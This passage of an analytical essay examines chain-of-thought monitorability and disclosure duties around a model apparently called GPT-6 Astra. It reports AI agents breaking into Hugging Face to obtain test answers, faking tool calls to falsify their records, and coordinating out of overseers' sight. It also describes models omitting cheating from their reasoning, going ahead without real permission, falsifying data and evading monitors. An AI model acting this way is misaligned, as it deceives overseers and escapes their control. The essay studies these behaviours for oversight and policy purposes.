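Depth describes what a design allows. To measure what a model can do without a chain of thought, researchers give it tasks that take people a known or estimated time, make it answer at once, and plot its success rate against the human times. The no-chain-of-thought time horizon is the human time at which the model's success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty, since the model itself answers almost immediately.

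The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran this test on competition mathematics before Astra's release, and OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate. Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, or close copies of them, in which case the model could have recalled answers instead of working them out.

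*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate attempt with 37 sets of tasks, including logic puzzles, coding and science questions. This range makes the estimate less vulnerable to contamination in competition mathematics alone, but the tasks were too easy. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, which left too few failures to locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On the 31 sets with short answers, the fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. When they instead dropped the sets that gave no useful variation, they got 9.2 minutes. Their overall estimate was 15 to 40 minutes, though they considered anything from 8 minutes to an hour possible. The same research programme had estimated 3.0 minutes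 for GPT-5.5.

AISI's estimate is therefore probably about right, though nobody can measure this precisely enough to justify the decimal place. Astra's horizon also varied widely between tasks. It was about 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle and 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from a record of actions. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. When the researchers required 80% success instead of 50%, the 19 minutes fell to a minute and a half. These results don't show that Astra can reliably do the equivalent of half an hour of human thinking without writing anything down.

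A small increase in depth may greatly lengthen the horizon. Experiments with open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers would double it, although the researchers were not very confident in that number. If loops worked as well as extra layers, increasing the 80-layer model's depth to 1.75 times the original would double the horizon slightly more than twice, making it over four times as long. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* predicts that loops will help less than layers.

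Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra's jump came from its design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause a related change in Astra, its greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Redwood Research considers the cause of Astra's lower monitorability unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Raschka thinks that more capable models make fewer mistakes and need to write out less of their working. The time horizon is useful partly because it can detect the change whatever the cause. It is also the easiest of these measurements for outsiders to make, since they can run the test through the ordinary programming interface without seeing any raw reasoning.

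### Whether a person can follow the text

AISI also found that people could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though Astra wrote more tersely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and used more unclear phrases. AISI expected that some, but not all, of those phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context. It tested only single exchanges, but had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning became harder to follow late in longer tasks. Companies give agents these longer tasks, so deployers' monitors may have to read text that is harder to understand than AISI's main finding suggests.

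Reasoning written in grammatical English can also be less informative than it should be. In the Impossible Coding Tasks test, OpenAI found that Astra often described a rule-breaking workaround as normal code organisation, whereas Sol had written more explicitly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI did not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor looking for an admission would have had less evidence.

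Davies and Bearman suggest scoring each chain of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), based on whether a person who speaks the user's language could follow the reasoning without help. A language model would assign the scores after researchers had calibrated it against human ratings. Google DeepMind already reports legibility in roughly this way, but Anthropic and OpenAI use other definitions, so readers can't compare the three companies' results.

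An average score can hide the cases that matter most. If 99 chains of thought score 4 and one scores 0, the average is 3.96, even if the model cheated only in the one that nobody could read. A developer could guard against this by also reporting how many chains fell below some minimum and by scoring long agent tasks separately, though even a perfect score would show only that the text was clear.

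### Whether reading the reasoning helps an overseer

The most direct test is whether a monitor catches more when it can read the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of this kind, covering 24 test environments. In each, one model performs a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The researchers already know the right answer from another source.

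Some evaluations change the task slightly, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. In a third group, the monitor must predict something that a separate check can establish, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

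OpenAI's main score for a monitor multiplies the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every case catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero.

The researchers compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything. In almost every setting, the monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. For example, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, its wrong answers look just like honest failures, and only its reasoning might show that it knew the right ones.

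Monitoring also worked better when models reasoned at greater length. OpenAI found that a smaller model with more time to reason could roughly match a larger model running at low effort, while being easier to monitor. It called the extra computation a "monitorability tax". However, monitors did very poorly on a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

Nine months later, OpenAI ran the evaluations on Astra and reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. Monitors that read only Astra's reasoning did worse than they had with Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse, while those that saw only actions did better. OpenAI attributed most of the decline to shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. When it compared longer chains of equal length, much of the gap closed.

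Comparing reasoning chains of equal length helps researchers find the cause of the decline in monitorability, but is less useful to deployers, who choose an effort setting and accept whatever length the model produces. At the medium setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and was less monitorable in almost every test. A developer that published only the equal-length comparison would make the decline look smaller than the one its customers would experience.

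Davies and Bearman want to track how much reading a model's reasoning helps monitors, by comparing the scores of monitors that can see it with those of monitors that can't. They acknowledge that a shrinking gap is ambiguous, since the reasoning may have become less informative or monitors may have become better at judging actions. With Astra, monitors' scores got worse with the reasoning and improved without it. Readers would need both scores to know why the gap narrowed.

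The evaluations have other limits. Each one tests for a single property, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's staff examined individual cases and traced some of the apparent differences between Astra and Sol to the monitor's mistakes, or to scores based on very few examples. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so scores from ordinary conditions may overstate how much a monitor would catch if a model were trying to hide something.

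### When readable text is unfaithful

Monitors do better on average when they can read a model's reasoning, but any particular chain of thought may still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman identify several ways this can happen, each of which calls for a different test.

A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers look for this by planting a cue that changes the model's answer and checking whether the cue appears in its reasoning. When OpenAI tried this on one set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale, even in longer chains of reasoning. Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers to the same questions more often than Sol did, so a user reading those answers might have learned more about the influence than a monitor reading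 the reasoning.

Researchers can cut or alter a model's chain of thought and see whether its answers get worse. Even if they do, the model may not have needed what the text said, because producing the text may have helped only by allowing more computation before the answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an experiment in which researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, from 77%, although the numbers were irrelevant to the problems. On several other sets of tasks, the padding made little or no difference. The researchers supplied the numbers, so the experiment does not show that Astra pads its own reasoning.

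In principle, a model could also hide information in its choice or order of words. Researchers test for this by paraphrasing the chain of thought and checking whether performance drops. OpenAI's own tests, which used a different method, suggested that Astra can't conceal substantial reasoning inside unrelated text.

A model that passes one of these tests may fail another. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer reports a full set.

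Further evidence comes from models that misbehaved without being asked to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that cheated on its evaluations by, for example, searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. When AISI's staff asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their chains of thought, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

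Developers can make this problem worse through training. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a chain of thought pressures a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, and the mentions fall by half. Anyone judging from the text alone would think the training was working, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before and only mentioned them less often.

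Some good news in Astra's system card calls for similar caution. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found 34 serious instances of misbehaviour by Astra, against 73 by Sol. It identified them by judging the models' chains of thought. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating evidence, so OpenAI may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. Some of the fall is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests of its actions. In one, it tried to get round a warning or restriction in 19% of runs, against 64% for Sol.

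Chains of thought are still useful to an overseer. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's evaluations show that such plans turn up often enough to be worth looking for. A clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, and weaker still if the developer trained the model in a way that rewards clean text.

### Claims precise enough to be false

A developer could defend the sentence "our model reasons in natural language" by choosing whichever of the five meanings is true. It could be held liable for a false statement only if evidence could contradict what it said. The following table gives an example of such a statement for each measure. The figures are invented, except for the depth of the looped 80-layer model.

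| Measure | What it leaves out | A claim that evidence could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a chain of thought | Whether the model needed it | "The model wrote at least 100 tokens of reasoning in 99% of our test tasks" |
| Opaque serial depth | Whether the text is clear or true, and how much of the depth the model uses | "No setting allows more than 12,040 steps without readable text, by Redwood's method" |
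| No-chain-of-thought time horizon | Tasks unlike those in the test | "Without writing, the model solves half the problems in this set that take people 30 minutes" |
| Legibility score | Whether the text is true | "The average was 3.6 out of 4, and 1% of chains scored below 2" |
| Faithfulness test | Kinds of unfaithfulness the test was not built to find | "When a planted hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 85% of the time" |
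| Monitorability score | Other misbehaviour, and deliberate concealment | "Our monitor caught 80% of known cheating with the reasoning and 50% without it" |

Opaque serial depth supports the firmest claim, because an engineer with the model's design could repeat the calculation and the result would not depend on the choice of tasks. But it is the least direct measure of whether an overseer would notice if something went wrong, which is what most people want to know. Monitorability scores measure this more directly, but they depend on the tests, the monitor and the effort setting. A score can be true or false only as a report of an experiment, and even an accurate one is little guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

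No existing test could establish a broad claim such as "the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning". A developer could state the claim as an opinion, and the legal question would then be whether the developer had a reasonable basis for it. Results from a single type of faithfulness test would provide only weak support.

Even a precise and accurate figure can mislead if it describes a setting that few customers use. Suppose a developer measures monitorability at the highest effort setting, where chains of thought are long, and gets an excellent score. Publishing only that score would be a half-truth if most deployers choose the medium setting to save money and the developer knows that monitors do much worse there.

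## Whether the change in GPT-6 Astra was a material fact

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that monitors could learn less from the model's chain of thought than from its predecessor's. It did not describe the design change that journalists had reported two days earlier. Whether "the change" was material therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the reduced monitorability or the design change, and on who is making a decision and what that decision is.

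### What outsiders knew, and when

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale and would need stronger safeguards before release. The Information published its report on recurrent depth the same day, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Some officials may have known more than the public, because the Trump administration was conducting a voluntary review of the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

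By 2 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had replied on social media that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim pointed out that he did not deny the looping, and OpenAI referred back to his post when asked for more detail. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that OpenAI disputed The Information's account. But *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. A reader of all this could reasonably conclude that Astra used some looping, but could not tell how much.

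Pachocki's comparison allowed for anything from half of GPT-4's depth to twice its depth. If GPT-5.6 Sol were at the bottom of that range and Astra at the top, Astra would be four times as deep as the model it replaced, and the statement would still be true. Nothing public suggests that the gap was so large. But deployers in September were choosing between Astra and Sol, so a comparison with GPT-4, a 2023 model, was of little use to them.

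OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in the system card, and listed the decline among the seven most important things to know about the launch in the shorter safety overview. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such results, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted, and OpenAI met that request.

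OpenAI disclosed much less about Astra's design. Its account of the training covers the data and the use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not how the model's layers are arranged. In the long section on monitorability, OpenAI mentions architecture only to deny that "any architectural changes" explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The word "any" leaves it unclear whether the architecture changed at all.

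Two senators then wrote to Altman. One of them, Richard Blumenthal (2026), asked on 9 September what OpenAI had done to assess whether technical changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight and record-keeping. He also asked why OpenAI had released a model it knew was less monitorable, and requested answers by 24 September. Blumenthal could cite an OpenAI employee's post about the decline in monitorability, but he had to cite an outside researcher's warning about the change in design.

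Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI the next day. According to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, he pointed out that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models even though OpenAI ranked it among its safest. He asked what risk standard had justified the release, set a deadline of 17 September, and said that OpenAI should stop offering any model it could not show to be monitorable enough. His demand rested on the drop in monitorability that OpenAI had published, and would have made sense even if nobody had reported the looping.

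### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's staff attribute the decline mainly to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, a researcher there, wrote that it came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes in architecture or from training that directly rewarded or penalised the contents of the chain of thought. On this account, a more capable model can solve harder problems inside its forward passes, so it writes less down and leaves less evidence in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought rose together with its ability to work without one. That control also grew during reinforcement learning, when a model's architecture normally stays fixed, so architecture alone can't explain the growth.

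A further reason, according to Pachocki, is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other models. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free from pressure to look good.

Critics doubt that capability alone explains the change. Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning rose much faster than the trend in earlier models suggested, so OpenAI may have changed something besides scale. Reinforcement learning also increased Astra's control over its chain of thought, which it had not done in earlier models. Looping is an obvious possible cause, since it is meant to let a model do more computation before it next writes something.

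Korbak and his critics could both be right about why Astra became harder to monitor. Looping gets more capability out of a model of a given size, so it could have contributed to the jump in intelligence that Korbak described. OpenAI's denial in the system card covers Astra's control over its chain of thought, but not its ability to work without one. Korbak made his broader denial in a social media post.

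OpenAI could probably settle much of this by training two smaller models that differ only in looping and testing how much each can do without writing out its reasoning. Outsiders cannot run that comparison on Astra's design. OpenAI was still investigating the causes when it published the card.

Whether looping or greater capability caused the decline matters most for predicting later models. If looping caused it, OpenAI could reverse it, or make it far worse, by changing the design. If capability caused it, every developer should expect the same decline as its models improve, and a disclosure rule that covered only architecture would miss it.

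### Deployers

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its purchasing. (The figures here are invented.) Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will take an unauthorised action that costs $5 million, so the expected annual loss without monitoring is $100,000. A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought catches 90% of such actions in time to stop them, which reduces the expected loss to $10,000. If the company then switches to a model whose reasoning reveals less, and the monitor catches only 60%, the expected loss rises to $40,000.

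An extra $30,000 a year could easily change the company's decision, which is more than the test in *TSC* requires. If the new model would save $25,000 in staff time, the company should keep the old one. Or it could take the new model and limit the size of the agent's payments.

Astra's published results don't give a deployer the detection rates for its own tasks, but they suggest that having the model reason for longer would help. Suppose a higher effort setting brings the purchasing company's detection rate back to 80%. The company's undetected loss would fall from $40,000 to $20,000 a year, so it could spend up to $20,000 a year on the extra computing without losing money. A deployer that didn't know about the decline would have no reason to pay for the higher setting.

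Knowing about the looping would add less, because once a deployer knows how well monitors work on the model it is buying, the cause makes little difference to its estimate of this year's losses. The cause matters more to a company committing itself for several years. If the developer adds more loops to the next version and detection falls to 30%, the undetected loss would be $70,000, which is $30,000 more than with the current version. If the chance of this were 25%, the expected extra loss would be about $7,500 a year. A company negotiating a three-year contract might ask for the right to leave if the design changes, while one that pays by the month can wait to see whether it does.

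The fall in monitorability was material to deployers that give agents real authority. The looping was material only to those of them making long commitments. Neither would matter much to a business where a person checks all the model's output. The fact that Astra reasons in language was not material to any of these deployers, because Sol did too.

### Regulators and the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of how useful readable reasoning is to investigators comes from an incident seven weeks before Astra's release. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a letter to the company that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, undisclosed model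 with lowered guardrails. OpenAI had given the models a cybersecurity test, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. The agent was loose on the internet for more than four days and also targeted a second AI company.

OpenAI gave Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records from only one week of the operation, according to press reports that Blumenthal cited. The disclosures and outside audits described agents that set up their own message board, worried about being caught, and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators had been able to piece together what happened.

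Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation for Redwood, wrote that his team had relied heavily on chains of thought. The agents had tampered with their own records, partly by faking tool calls, so investigators could not simply trust the log of their actions. A model that could plan such fakes without writing out its reasoning would have left investigators with a false record and much less to check it against.

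Readable reasoning did not prevent the break-in. Hashim reports that many people think OpenAI could have stopped it much sooner with better monitoring, but the reasoning was useful mostly afterwards, when somebody went back and read it. Some of the evidence also came from outside researchers, who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI had communicated for weeks. Those posts were actions, which outsiders could read without access to the models' private reasoning.

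Even so, an official who may have to investigate the next incident would want to know if the next model's reasoning will be a poorer source of evidence. The recurrence matters as well as the decline in monitorability, because a monitorability score describes a model the developer has already tested, whereas the design gives some idea of what the developer could do next. It-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* reports that Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether Astra itself was significantly harder to monitor. He worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively and destroy monitoring altogether. A regulator could respond by asking for notice before any large increase.

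Politicians' requests are consistent with this. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested. Blumenthal asked about recurrent depth by name. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models.

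These requests are only moderate evidence, because members of Congress are not regulators and their interest followed a burst of press coverage. Some official activity that September was about the Hugging Face incident rather than Astra's design, including the investigation Senator Josh Hawley opened on the day of Van Hollen's letter and the questions from 15 state attorneys general that CyberScoop reported.

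The case for materiality to regulators holds even without the letters, because under *Basic*, materiality depends on both the probability and the magnitude of an event. The chance that more looping would let a serious incident go unexplained may have been small in September 2026, but an official responsible for public safety has to take such an incident seriously even if it is unlikely. Both the fall in monitorability and the change in design were therefore material to that official.

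### Users

Chatbot users decide whether to believe an answer, whether to check it, and perhaps whether to pay for a different product. The change in Astra was material to them only if knowing about it would carry real weight in one of those decisions. Little of the public evidence on Astra is relevant to this question. The most relevant is OpenAI's test with health questions, where Astra's answers revealed more than Sol's about what had influenced them, even though its reasoning was less monitorable.

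Researchers could test whether the change was material by giving two groups identical answers from the same assistant and telling only one group that the model had worked out most of each answer without writing it down. They could count how often people in each group checked a source, changed a decision or chose a different product. Ratings of trust would be weaker evidence, since people can say they trust a system less and still use it as before.

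Users who let a model act for them are closer to deployers. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. Suppose one of these agents has a 1% chance each year of making an unauthorised payment of $3,000, and detection falls from 90% to 60%. The user's expected undetected loss rises from $3 to $12 a year. Hardly anyone would change assistants over the extra $9, but across 10 million users the increase is $90 million. A change like this can therefore matter a great deal to the official who is supposed to protect all users, even if it is too small to matter to any one of them.

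Four senators, two from each party, have called system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI models, according to Senator Britt's office. A food label lists what shoppers can act on, not the factory's machinery. By that standard, users of an agent that can spend their money might want to know whether anyone is monitoring it and how well the monitoring works, but the number of times the model runs its layers would be immaterial to nearly all of them.

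### Whether the outcry is evidence

No market price shows which facts about an AI model matter, but researchers and commentators reacted sharply to the report about Astra. Greenblatt wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Marcus (2026) issued his warning in *Red Alert* before OpenAI published the system card, so he was responding to the reported design and not to the measured decline.

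Some of these people were clearly responding to information. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true. After Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, Larsen wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed and seemed to involve only a minor increase in depth. Share prices often recover similarly when a company replaces a vague rumour with a specific figure. Informed readers evidently used the depth comparison, and would have found a more exact figure useful.

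There was also plenty of confusion. Kahn wrote that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer, which is not true of Astra. The headline of Chivers (2026), *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, would fit any language model, since all of them do some of their work internally.

Astra has greater control over its chain of thought than Sol. OpenAI measures this control by telling a model how to write its reasoning, such as by alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI considers the increase undesirable because a model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something from a monitor. Forkast described the increase as an improvement.

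A price movement would be better evidence than this outcry, because traders who misread the news lose money, while a researcher who overreacts on social media risks only some credibility. People who study monitoring were also bound to react strongly to news about it. Customers may have felt differently. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that Astra was delighting its fans by completing tasks with very little human help. Several of the experts Kahn quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. That risk is a good reason for public concern, but it has little bearing on whether to buy Astra.

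The outcry therefore shows that the design mattered to specialists, including some whom officials consult, but it is little evidence of what mattered to deployers or users. The confusion does not count against materiality, because much of it arose when people had only an anonymous leak and a brief reply to work from. A developer that withheld the details has little reason to complain that the public got them wrong.

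### The case that the change was immaterial

OpenAI could argue that it still monitored what Astra did, so a less informative chain of thought made little practical difference. OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and its monitors have access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. A monitor can usually flag highly destructive actions even without the reasoning.

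But a monitor that checks only actions can miss subtler misconduct, such as deliberately poor work on safety research. Even monitors with access to everything were generally less effective on Astra than on Sol. At Hugging Face, agents had falsified some of the records that an action-only monitor would rely on.

Better behaviour is a stronger answer, at least for deployers. In the purchasing example, suppose the yearly chance of an unauthorised action also falls from 2% to 1%. The undetected loss drops from $40,000 to $20,000, still double the original $10,000. The chance would have to fall to 0.5% to offset the weaker monitoring fully. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol, and a reduction of that size would not be enough in this example.

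Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a larger difference. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. An improvement that large would outweigh almost any loss in the ability to detect misbehaviour. But Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a very high effort setting, against 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. A cautious deployer would want to know about both the improvement and the weaker means of checking it.

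OpenAI's later conduct gives the argument some support. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that OpenAI decided in late September not to release Astra's successor because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on "staying within scope and authorization". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had the most information about the model, and the reason it gave concerned what the model did, not how it reasoned. OpenAI still cared about monitoring, though. In Astra's system card, it had said that it would not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit.

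OpenAI's best argument is that it disclosed the effect, though not the mechanism. Courts judge an omitted fact against everything else the reader knows. Anyone who had read the safety overview knew that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and for most deployers the looping would have been a further technical detail. OpenAI also warned that similar declines in future generations would probably soon make it much less confident in its monitoring, so readers also had notice of the trend.

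The argument is much weaker for anyone who needs to predict the next model. A decline that comes from growing capability will probably continue across generations, whatever the developer does. But a developer that has learned to train looped models can choose to add many more loops at once, and a regulator who knows only about the past decline will not expect that. The leak also did not make official disclosure unnecessary. A company can defend an omission by showing that its audience already knew the fact, but an anonymous report that the company disputes is a poor basis for that defence.

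### What a yes-or-no answer would have shown

If the law had required OpenAI to disclose only whether Astra's reasoning remained in natural language before releasing it, OpenAI could truthfully have answered yes, because Astra writes a chain of thought that people can generally follow. The answer for Sol would also have been yes. A deployer comparing the two answers would have seen no difference between the models, and might have taken the matching answers as an assurance that nothing had changed.

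Every transformer does some of its reasoning in its layers and some in text, and developers can shift the balance gradually. If five generations in a row each doubled the depth of the one before, the last would be 32 times as deep as the original, but the developer might still be able to answer yes each time it was asked whether the model's reasoning remained in natural language.

Asking developers whether a model is looped would not solve the problem. They would have to answer yes for a small model that runs 22 layers twice and no for an ordinary model with 94 layers, even though the ordinary model is more than twice as deep.

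| Question on the form | Honest answer for Astra | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model reason in natural language? | Yes | Nothing that distinguishes it from Sol |
| Does it run any layers more than once? | Yes, if The Information was right | That the design changed, but not by how much |
| How deep is it compared with the model it replaces? | Not public | The size of the design change, but not its effect |
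| Do monitors learn less from its reasoning than from its predecessor's? | Yes | The effect, but not the cause |

In September 2026 OpenAI answered the question about monitors in detail. On depth, it offered only the comparison with GPT-4.

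## Summaries shown in place of the model's reasoning

OpenAI measured Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability using monitors that read the raw text. Its customers see at most a summary, which can leave out things the model wrote.

### How developers make summaries

A separate model summarises Claude's reasoning, and the summary can appear while Claude is still working. Anthropic tells programmers that Claude never receives the summary, so the summary cannot influence the answer. The answer may also depend on a step that the summary omits. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers that predates Astra, describes concise and detailed summaries, though not every model offers both.

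On a hard task, a summariser might cut 30,000 tokens of reasoning to 300. Most of what it removes will be arithmetic, repetition and abandoned attempts that few readers want, but it may also remove steps that an auditor would have kept.

AISI saw a step of this kind when it tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. Astra asked the user for permission before certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. OpenAI reported in the system card that, in some of those cases, the raw chain of thought showed that Astra had recognised the messages as automated. "Asked for permission, received a reply and continued" would be an accurate summary, but it would omit Astra's recognition that the reply was automated, which is the fact an investigator most needs.

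Summaries can also hide doubt. For example, a patient might ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model might write that it thinks they are, then that they are not, fail to recall the maximum dose and finally conclude that they are. A summariser might reduce this to "Checked for interactions and confirmed that the combination is safe." Reading the original might have led the patient to ring a pharmacist, which the summary makes seem unnecessary.

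Astra's terse style adds to the difficulty. A summariser that turns an unclear phrase into fluent English has to guess the phrase's meaning, and the reader sees only the guess.

### What each developer shows

Anthropic has become less open about its models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, returned its full reasoning. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic switched to summaries, although it said at first that most chains of thought were short enough to show in full. *Extended thinking*, an older page of Anthropic's documentation, told the few customers who needed the full text to contact sales. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, customers get a summary only if they ask for one. All Things How, a how-to site, called this a "silent change", because programs that had been displaying summaries would receive empty blocks. Anthropic says that leaving out the summary lets the answer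 start sooner.

| Developer | By default | On request | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Empty field on recent models | A summary, or short progress updates from some models | No setting returns it |
| OpenAI | No summary | A summary, for which OpenAI may first verify the customer's organisation | Not available |
| Google (Gemini API) | Answer only | A "thought summary" | Not available |
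| DeepSeek (R1) | Full chain of thought | – | Shown to everyone |

Even specialists can get these practices wrong. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that Anthropic returns the raw chain of thought to customers who request it through a display setting called "enabled". In Anthropic's documentation, "enabled" is a value that turns thinking on, and no display setting returns the raw text. Ansari worked from pages saved in May 2026, about a year after the switch to summaries.

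The survey correctly reports that OpenAI exposes only summaries. Ansari reports that programmers using Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, receive only an encrypted signature. Programmers using Google's Gemini API can get summaries, so the finding does not hold for Google as a whole. A regulator who relied on the survey would wrongly believe that Anthropic's customers could check Claude's reasoning for themselves.

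### Why developers withhold the original

One commercial reason for showing summaries is that a competitor can train a smaller model on a larger model's reasoning, a technique called distillation, and cheaply get much of the larger model's ability. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to build R1. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a blog post, recounts that DeepSeek then showed R1's full reasoning to all its users, who liked it so much that Western developers came under pressure to do the same. DeepSeek had less to lose by showing the reasoning, though, because it also lets anyone download the model.

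Raw reasoning can also contain dangerous material, such as details a model works through before deciding to refuse a request. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries. This is a good argument for removing some passages, but auditors will often need to see the same ones. If an agent plans how to break into a server, a filter should remove the technical details of the plan that an auditor is looking for.

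The best argument for withholding the original reasoning, raised by Korbak and colleagues, is that publicity might push developers to train it to look safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, had the same concern. In January 2026 it declined to recommend publishing raw chains of thought, so that developers would not feel pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" them for the public. Summaries reduce this pressure because the developer can polish what the public reads without changing the underlying reasoning. But for the same reason, a reassuring summary is poor evidence that the model's reasoning was safe.

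None of these concerns is a reason for a developer to hide that a text is a summary, or how often summaries are wrong or missing. Publishing an error rate, for example, would not give competitors text they could use to train a model.

### When no summary arrives

AISI found that OpenAI's programming interface did not consistently return summaries of Astra's reasoning. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. AISI had intended to use summaries to monitor models during its cyber evaluations. It warned that the gaps could undermine this kind of monitoring if they persisted in ordinary use. The 80% figure is the worst case AISI saw in a short period of testing, and AISI did not say what caused the gaps.

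OpenAI's customers had already raised this problem in a thread on the company's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff calls missing summaries "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request includes tools, and suggests leaving the tools out. This doesn't help people running agents, which need tools to do their job and are the kind of system that most needs monitoring.

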